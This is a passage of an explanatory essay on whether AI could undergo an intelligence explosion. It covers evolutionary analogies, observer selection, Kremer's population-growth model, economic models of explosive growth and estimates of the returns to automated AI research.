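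Small gains in copying accuracy could produce such a jump. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners first fails after ten attempts on average. At 95% it takes 20 attempts, and at 99% it takes 100. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Each skill might have its own sudden threshold while the total number of skills a species can pass on rises smoothly.

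Ngo also suggested a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, their progress would be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Another commenter sided with Christiano and compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. Anyone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, but only because the student had not been studying algebra before. Nobody has run the monkey experiment, and the fossil record cannot show how it would turn out.

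Developers may overlook simple improvements too. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. He cited how most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple versions. When researchers return to a neglected idea, they may have far more compute, which would make the eventual jump larger. Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. If they train AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over, they are selecting for a substitute, much as evolution did.

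Christiano's argument is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the abruptness of human evolution. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because progress can accelerate smoothly and still become very fast. It also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. If simple changes would make an ape much better at technology, then a small change in design can greatly increase ability, whatever natural selection was favouring at the time.

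### Observer selection

Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares the possibility that most planets with life also produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation would find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence, so that observation alone may not be enough to determine which possibility is true.

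Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% after tails, so she gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence that many people exist. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms then makes heads and tails equally likely.

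Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the existence of humans is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because many more observers like us would exist if it did. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the question open, so answering it requires details of Earth's history.

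Some abilities evolved more than once. Observers will always find that each step towards intelligence happened in their own ancestry, but those steps need not have happened in other lineages. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift food out of a tube. Complex learning was therefore probably not very hard to evolve once nervous systems existed.

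This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so the shared ancestor may already have had some rare and lucky feature. Octopus brains may also work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human intelligence. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by becoming the dominant toolmaker.

The timing of evolution limits how much luck could have been involved. Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Two locks are easy, and the other three take an average of one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours. Most people fail. Among the few who succeed, each of the three hard locks takes about a quarter of an hour, and this would be true even of a lock that takes a million years on average.

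A "hard step" in evolution is one that would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. On planets where intelligence evolved, hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through the planet's history, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, so intelligence arrived about four-fifths of the way through. The chance of completing n hard steps in a given time rises as the nth power of that time. If there were seven hard steps, intelligence would have arrived this early on 21% (0.8^7) of the planets where it evolved, and if there were a hundred, on about one in five billion.

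Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considered the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short for even one. His conclusion is reasonable if the prerequisites for such a step were first met only a few million years ago. It is weaker if many earlier animals also met them, because the step might then have failed to occur for tens of millions of years before one lineage made it.

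The timing of evolution is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took nearly as long to appear as Earth will stay habitable, although nothing in biology links the two periods. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, few civilisations would arise as late as ours. Carter therefore thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

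Shulman and Bostrom asked whether human-level AI is feasible, and AI progress since 2012 is now more direct evidence on that question than evolution is. The correction for selection effects matters much less when comparing stages of hominid evolution. If luck was needed only at a few hard steps, it did not make the progress between them look easier than it was.

### Evolution's search and the engineer's

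A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for an engineer. Complex cells and multicellular life each took roughly a billion years to evolve, but engineers have no comparable trouble building complicated things from complicated parts. Yudkowsky's clearest example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times, for instance in a molecule that supplies cells with energy. A half-evolved wheel is of little use to an animal. Natural selection cannot preserve a useless part for the sake of a later design, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it.

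Yudkowsky inferred that each stage of intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, although evolution had a long head start. Even if so, the effort engineers need could rise from one stage to the next while evolution's stayed steady. Suppose that evolution needed 100 units of effort for each of two stages, while engineers need one unit for the first and 50 for the second. The engineers need less effort than evolution at both stages, but their effort still rises 50-fold.

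He considered a case in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He said this would astonish him, because evolution covered the second stretch in a small fraction of the time it needed for the first. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so he thought of human intelligence as a small addition to what engineers would already have built. Expecting trouble at that last step means assuming an irregularity for which there is no evidence.

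This reply works best if engineers develop mental abilities in the same order as evolution did, and they have not. Language models learned to write software without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse or an early hominid. Yudkowsky allowed for such a route, remarking that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still be exceptionally good at programming, and perhaps good enough to improve itself to the human level. If AI reaches human performance by a different route, evolution's steady progress over the last stretch before humans is weak evidence of how hard AI's next step will be.

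Foresight makes an engineer's search easier, and it lets engineers combine ideas from separate projects and adopt an improvement at once, without waiting hundreds of generations for it to spread. It helps much less when nobody can predict what a change will do. Ngo observes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that optimising algorithms do most of the design work in modern AI. People choose the general structure and the training method, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers in ways that people understand poorly. Researchers can choose their trials more intelligently than natural selection does, but they often have to train a model and test it to find out whether a new method works.

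Pure trial and error on evolution's scale would take too much computing power to be practical. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all animals, including insects, together have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. Simulating a billion years of those neurons' activity in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10^16. Engineers could reduce the computation by leaving out immune systems, parasites and other distractions, but the reduction might be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, and Shulman and Bostrom saw no good way to tell.

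AI developers have reached their present results with far less computation than that, so they have searched more efficiently than evolution. They also trained their models on text written by intelligent people, and evolution had no such help. No comparable text exists beyond the human level, so their advantage may shrink there.

### Genes, culture and cooperation in AI

A self-improving AI could become more capable in several of the ways humans did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, matches three kinds of recursive self-improvement to processes in human evolution.

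| Process | In humans | In AI | How far AI has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Changes to DNA | Changes to code, model designs and chips | In use, with people directing the work |
| Cultural | Knowledge kept in books, tools and teaching | Proofs, software and training data that later systems reuse | Partly in use and likely to grow |
| Cooperative | Specialists free up time and resources for further specialisation | Specialised AIs free up compute for a larger and more varied group | Little so far |

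AI differs most from people in genetic improvement. Human DNA changes too slowly to have contributed much to recent progress, whereas developers can change an AI's code quickly and precisely. AI already helps them search for better network designs and lay out chips. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and refine programs, to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which takes up much of the computation in AI. Genewein and colleagues call such self-improvement loops weak because people still take part in them.

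Cultural improvement can continue even when an AI's design stays fixed. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Developers can similarly let a language model use extra compute on hard problems and then train its successor on the best answers. Genewein and colleagues think this may already be happening. Such training complicates the idea that culture was a one-time gain, because an AI can keep adding to the human library after inheriting it.

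Genewein and colleagues illustrate the value of cooperation with Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with all the right books. Today's groups of AI agents often consist of one general model given different instructions. They gain mostly by working in parallel, which saves time but does not create new specialists. It is unclear whether specialisation will matter as much for AI as it did for people.

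The comparison with human evolution identifies ways for AI to improve, but not how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Genewein and colleagues accept that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, and they consider evaluation one of the most plausible obstacles. Natural selection needs no separate test of whether a change works, because organisms that do worse leave fewer descendants. AI developers have to measure improvement themselves, often with slow and expensive experiments. If AI produces changes faster than people or other AIs can check them, progress may stall, or each generation may build on the mistakes of the last.

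## What humans have been able to reinvest

Human DNA has changed too slowly to explain recent progress, so people must have compounded their gains in some other way. Yudkowsky's second premise is that agriculture, science and computing produced compound returns while the brain stayed the same. But it is hard to say what counts as reinvestment, because a society that uses a better harvest to support more children, schools and workshops is also reinvesting its gains in thinking, even if no individual brain improves.

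### What people could and could not improve

| What goes into thinking | Could people reinvest in it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | Yes | More than a thousandfold growth since 10,000 BC |
| Nutrition and schooling | Yes | Rising test scores in the twentieth century |
| Writing, institutions and tools | Yes | Knowledge that outlives its discoverers |
| Computers | Yes | Machines that do arithmetic, search and parts of design |
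| Brain size | No | Slightly smaller than 12,000 years ago |
| Neuron speed | No | At most about 200 signals a second |
| Basic neural algorithms | No | No deliberate change |
| Copies of a trained mind | No | Every newcomer starts from birth |

The bottom half of the table has hardly changed since our species appeared. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that technology progressed extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years. This supports the premise that brains stayed the same while technology grew. It also shows that growth can speed up enormously without brains improving.

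Yudkowsky considered one possible exception. The economic historian Gregory Clark used records of British merchants and shopkeepers to argue that more conscientious people became richer and had more children, so natural selection may have helped prepare the way for the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky treated this as a small caveat because the preceding centuries of discoveries are a much more obvious explanation.

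Computers are the hardest item to classify. They were already helping to make better chips by 2013, when the largest processors in Intel's Core i7 line had over two billion transistors and engineers could not have designed them without computers. But a computer speeds up only the steps that someone has programmed, and people still do the rest at the speed of neurons. Yudkowsky argued that physics would allow a mind to think at least a million times faster than a human, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds.

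### Test scores and embryo selection

People have made individual minds perform better on at least one measure, intelligence tests. Average scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek put the average rise between 1909 and 2013 at 0.28 points a year. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems and by 0.21 on tests of learned knowledge.

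Psychologists disagree about what improved. Flynn argued that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories, which raises their test scores. Someone in 1900, asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have said that dogs hunt rabbits, but the test gives credit for saying that both are mammals. Flynn rejected the idea that the gains were entirely in intelligence. The average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, and he found it absurd to conclude that such a person was close to intellectually disabled. Other researchers give more credit to nutrition and health.

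The trend has also reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose and then fell. They found both changes between brothers in the same family, so genetic differences between families cannot explain them. The Flynn effect is best understood as people making better use of the brains they have, and it may have limits that more schooling cannot overcome.

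Embryo selection would change the brain itself. A clinic would fertilise several eggs, use DNA to predict each embryo's intelligence, and implant the one with the highest prediction. Shulman and Bostrom analysed this in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) had announced as a preprint. They assumed that the predictions for one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the maximum gain is

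1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

Choosing the best of a hundred embryos raises the gain to only 18.8 IQ points, and choosing the best of a thousand raises it to 24.3. Choosing the best of ten for five generations in a row might add up to 65 points.

Later estimates are lower because DNA predicts test scores less well than this calculation assumes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives an upper bound of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6. For comparison, the same person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

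The time each round takes matters more here than the size of the gain. At 30 years per generation, even a gain of 11.5 points comes to less than 0.4 points a year, not much faster than the Flynn effect. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed a technique that would turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, which could fit several generations of selection into a few years. But the resulting children would still need about two decades to grow up and train before they could help improve the technique.

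### More people, more ideas

The number of minds has grown far more than their quality. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that this growth sustained itself. He reasoned that an invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them.

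Kremer combined this with an idea from Thomas Malthus, that population grows until people are as poor as before. Suppose that land earns a third of all income. With technology T and population N, income per person is then proportional to

T / N^(1/3).

If technology doubles, population can grow eightfold before income falls back to its old level, so population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. If technology in turn grows at a rate g · N, then

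dN/dt = 3g · N².

This equation has the same form as the one for Solomonoff's chip designers. Each doubling of population takes half as long as the last.

Kremer tested the model with population estimates going back a million years. At the start of that period there were about 125,000 early humans, and their population was growing by 0.0003% a year, a rate at which it would double in roughly 230,000 years. By 1800 the population was 900 million and growing by almost 0.6% a year, and by 1960 it was three billion and growing by 2%. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

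He also considered whether technology could have sped up without population growth. To match the ancient record, each advance would have had to make the next one much easier. The effect would have had to be so strong that the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have raised its growth rate eightfold, and nothing like that happened.

A second test compared regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions, which could support more people, developed technology faster. By 1500, for example, Eurasia and Africa together were far ahead of Australia, and Australia was ahead of Tasmania. The ranking fits the theory, but it rests on only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

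*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) provides stronger evidence for the Malthusian half of the loop, in which inventions lead to more people. It compares countries between AD 1 and 1500 and finds that better land and technology led to denser populations but hardly any increase in living standards. The other half of the loop, in which more people lead to more inventions, is harder to test.

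### Doubts about the long curve

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had accelerated in this way since the beginning of farming. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The archaeological data he trusted more conflicted at least weakly with Kremer's curve. Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but thought a one-time jump explained this at least as well. He added that the model probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth and may not predict acceleration at all if recent data are used to set one of its main parameters.

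Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an undercount in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast. The historians who compiled most of his figures also expected population to level off between major inventions, so they had no reason to make up a smooth acceleration. This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but even unbiased guesses are weak evidence.

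The early acceleration in Kremer's figures depends on the choice of start date and on an uncertain population estimate. The figures imply that population grew by 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.06% a year from then until 1500, an acceleration that the theory predicts. But if the first period starts in 5000 BC, its growth rate is 0.07%, and growth appears to have slowed. Growth also slowed if the population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's estimate, which is well within the range of possible error.

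Under Garfinkel's post, one commenter accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were unreliable but still favoured continuous acceleration. Discarding those figures removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, since they show slower growth than the curve predicts. The data after 1500 are better and show growth speeding up throughout the following centuries, which fits badly with a series of separate growth modes like Hanson's. Another commenter preferred separate jumps because they have concrete explanations, such as the switch from finding food to growing it.

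Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate is proportional to any fixed positive power of the economy's size, even a power below 1. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate is proportional to population, so the power is 1. David Roodman, who modelled the same history for Open Philanthropy, estimated a power of 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. That seems fair, so the ancient record only weakly supports any theory that more minds automatically bring faster growth.

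### When richer people had fewer children

Kremer's loop depended on people turning extra income into extra children, which they eventually stopped doing. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, described how new ways to grow wheat or raise sheep used to produce more people without making them much richer. In the past century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, similarly describes how living standards barely improved for thousands of years, then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

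Kremer extended his model to explain the change. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person begins to rise. Higher wages mean parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, particularly as women's earnings improve. Parents also invest more in each child's education, and birth rates fall. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%.

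*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog essay, plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

Economic growth continued because countries trained a larger share of their people as researchers and gave them better tools. That share cannot rise forever, and if the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

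### Labour that income can buy

AI could make the number of minds grow with income again. In an industrial economy, income buys more machines but not more people. If machines earn 30% of income and the supply of workers and land is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%. If AI could do all the work, income would buy workers too. Doubling the machines and AI workers together would raise output by 87%, with only land fixed.

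New technology can make up the shortfall. The following table shows how much technology must improve to do this each time the reproducible inputs double, based on illustrative income shares from Kremer. Growth accelerates if technology improves by more than this and slows if it improves by less.

| Economy | What income can multiply | Share of fixed inputs | Improvement needed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
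| Farming | People | 33% (land) | 26% |
| Industrial | Machines | 70% (workers and land) | 62% |
| Fully automated | Machines and AI workers | 10% (land) | 7% |

People do most of the research in an industrial economy, so doubling the number of machines does not double the research effort. The table leaves out this further handicap. In a fully automated economy, the machines would do the research as well.

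Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Cunningham and colleagues name as a foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. If machines produce all goods but people still do the research, the economy's growth rate keeps rising as technology improves, but output is always finite. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite within a finite time, provided new ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

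Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, or roughly 30% a year. They gave three reasons it might: income would again buy more workers, the AI workforce could expand quickly, and output would jump as automation spread. They weighed nine counterarguments and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour across the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

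Building AI workers could be much faster than raising human ones. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs as much as the worker earns in a year after running costs, and its owner spends half of those earnings on more hardware. The AI workforce then grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months. Even at its fastest, the human population took about 35 years to double. But earnings would probably fall as AI workers became common, and growth would then slow unless the hardware became cheaper too.

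The most serious objection is that some tasks may stay hard to automate. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on what machines cannot provide, and these remaining tasks limit growth. Aghion and his co-authors include this effect in their model. If AI took over 99% of today's work and everyone moved into the remaining 1%, output could rise at most a hundredfold. Such a limit would do more to prevent endless acceleration than to prevent a long period of very fast growth, since an economy growing at 30% a year would need nearly 18 years to expand that much.

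Research output might also grow more slowly than the number of AI workers. Yudkowsky himself thought that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade helped much more than extra staff. One explanation is that problems get harder as fields grow, and another is that important discoveries depend on earlier ones, so more researchers cannot reach them much sooner. He conceded that under either explanation, AIs spreading onto new hardware would do little better than human scientists working in parallel. He preferred to blame scientific bureaucracy, which a single AI might avoid.

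### The narrower premise

Yudkowsky's premise is true as he worded it, because he mentioned only brain size, neuron speed and low-level neural algorithms. But human growth did feed back into thinking in other ways. For thousands of years people turned food into more minds, and they improved those minds a little through health and schooling. They could raise the quality of minds only slowly, though, and adding more minds meant waiting for children to grow up. Eventually, higher incomes also stopped leading to faster population growth. AI need not have these limitations, because developers can improve a model and run more copies of it within months.

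The two loops support different forecasts. The growth models mostly restore the loop through numbers, which would produce the kind of boom Hanson expected, with many AI workers spread across the economy. Yudkowsky expected larger gains from better minds than from more of them. Humans have never completed a round of that kind of reinvestment, so history provides no estimate of the return. The nearest evidence is a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and test scores among living people, and Yudkowsky noted that differences in childhood nutrition and disease could account for part of it.

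## Whether better algorithms pay for the next improvement

The software loop resembles Kremer's loop between population and technology, with chips in place of land and AI researchers in place of people. It will weaken if the difficulty of improving algorithms grows faster than the AI workforce.

### The condition for acceleration

Most models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It gives the rate at which researchers improve a technology A:

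dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at once raises their total output only about 1.5-fold (2^0.6). The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

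In AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency. Once AI does all the research, L is the compute devoted to it, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = c · A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p exceeds 1, which happens when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r = λ/β exceeds 1. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together these multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so it rises when λ is larger than β.

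Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, so his values of r can't be compared directly with those in most other work on the subject. An r of 1.2 means that λ exceeds β by 0.2 in his notation, but that λ is 1.2 times β in most other work. The threshold is 1 in both cases.

### Two worked cases

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The initial growth rate g₀ is then ln(3), or 1.0986 a year. Solving the equation with fixed compute shows how the growth rate g changes over time t, in years:

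1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ − β) · t.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and progress accelerates. The growth rate is ten times higher after

0.9 / (0.2 × 1.0986) ≈ 4.1 years.

If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and progress slows. The growth rate halves after

1 / (0.2 × 1.0986) ≈ 4.6 years.

The next table shows how much algorithmic efficiency has improved by then in each case, with steady tripling in the middle for comparison.

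| Time since full automation | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 2 years | 18-fold | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| 4 years | 38,000-fold | 81-fold | 23-fold |

After a year, the three cases differ by less than current estimates of algorithmic progress do, so an outside observer could hardly tell which one was under way. After four years they are far apart. In the accelerating case, efficiency has risen 100,000-fold by the time the growth rate has risen tenfold, so returns must hold up over that whole range.

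### The jump when AI takes over

Both cases assume that automation doesn't immediately enlarge the research workforce, but it probably would. Chan and colleagues based their figure of at least millions of AI researchers on the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a developer's chips can generate. OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers at today's running costs, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction.

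Suppose, more cautiously, that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000. With λ at 0.6, the pace of progress rises 63-fold at once (1,000^0.6). Even if β is 0.8, so that progress slows from then on, efficiency would improve about 700,000-fold in the first year, equal to 12 years of progress at the old pace. An r below 1 therefore means that progress slows after the initial jump, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the looser sense of years of advances arriving within months.

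However, the equation may not hold for a 63-fold jump. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that Jones designed his model for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The model puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress additional researchers can make. This version no longer predicts infinite progress, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are harder to estimate.

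### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. If the pace of progress is steady, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × growth of research effort = β × growth of A.

The ratio r = λ/β is then the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2.

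Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared statistical methods for estimating r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and tried them on several kinds of software. The chess program Stockfish had some of the best data, because its rating shows how progress varied over time. Their estimate of r was about 0.8 for Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, where the data were much weaker. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, which puts r above 1.

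Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Those studies give only an average rate, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data.

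Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values well below the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending. With staff making up the other third, the continuous growth rates give

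1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Counting papers thus puts language models clearly above the threshold, and counting one company's inputs puts them just below it. Both counts leave out relevant research done elsewhere. The residual connections in modern language models, which let information skip past layers of the network, owe much to work on computer vision. OpenAI also builds on academic research. Inputs probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including university inputs would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

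AI researchers need compute to run experiments as well as to think. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one common assumption about how labour and compute combine, fixed compute would cut the effective r to a third of its value, putting all their estimates below 1. But Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite answers about how well labour can replace compute, depending on which version of their model they used.

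### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's three fields to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate 1.31-fold (2^0.39), so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes

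log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings.

Chan and colleagues took 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, based on recent estimates of software progress. They rounded the number of doublings up to nine and added up the shrinking times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out the jump in the workforce, so progress could be faster than this. It also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which could make it slower.

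The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas λ is supposed to allow for people duplicating one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the data can still determine the ratio of λ to β, though not either number separately. That hope is reasonable for deciding whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between the two exponents. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is about 0.43 and the difference falls to 0.17. The calculation then gives about three years, or about five if efficiency initially triples each year, so that the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

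When progress accelerates faster, efficiency also has to improve less before the pace reaches a given level. In the original calculation, the pace has risen tenfold by the time efficiency has improved about 360-fold, and by most estimates AI developers have improved efficiency by more than that since 2012. With the smaller difference between λ and β, efficiency would have to improve about a millionfold before the pace rose tenfold. Someone confident that r exceeds 1 can therefore still doubt that the pace would reach ten times its present level before returns fell.

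### How fast algorithms have improved

All these calculations require an estimate of past algorithmic progress, and the published estimates differ widely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, many of the fiercest debates in AI depend on this quantity, including the one over how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with an OpenAI model within months with less training compute.

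Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of 3 each year. This covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole development process, which also includes later training, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 3.5 a year, and Ho (2026) estimates a factor of 10.

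In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned what such figures measure, including an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without each of the period's main innovations. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding gains from other innovations, estimated from published research, brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

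Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage is modest in small models and grows with the compute used in training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the resulting progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models.

The next table shows the value of r that each rate would imply if research effort grew as fast as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. The comparison is only illustrative, because the rates cover different periods and different parts of AI development.

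| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.80 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Starting pace used by Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 1.6 |
| Ho, whole process | 10-fold | 2.0 |

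Whether the software loop accelerates can therefore depend on the choice of estimate alone. The higher figures include more of what developers do, such as training models to reason after pretraining, and the loop would include those improvements too. This favours the lower half of the table. However, much of this work is recent, and easy gains from a new method may not last.

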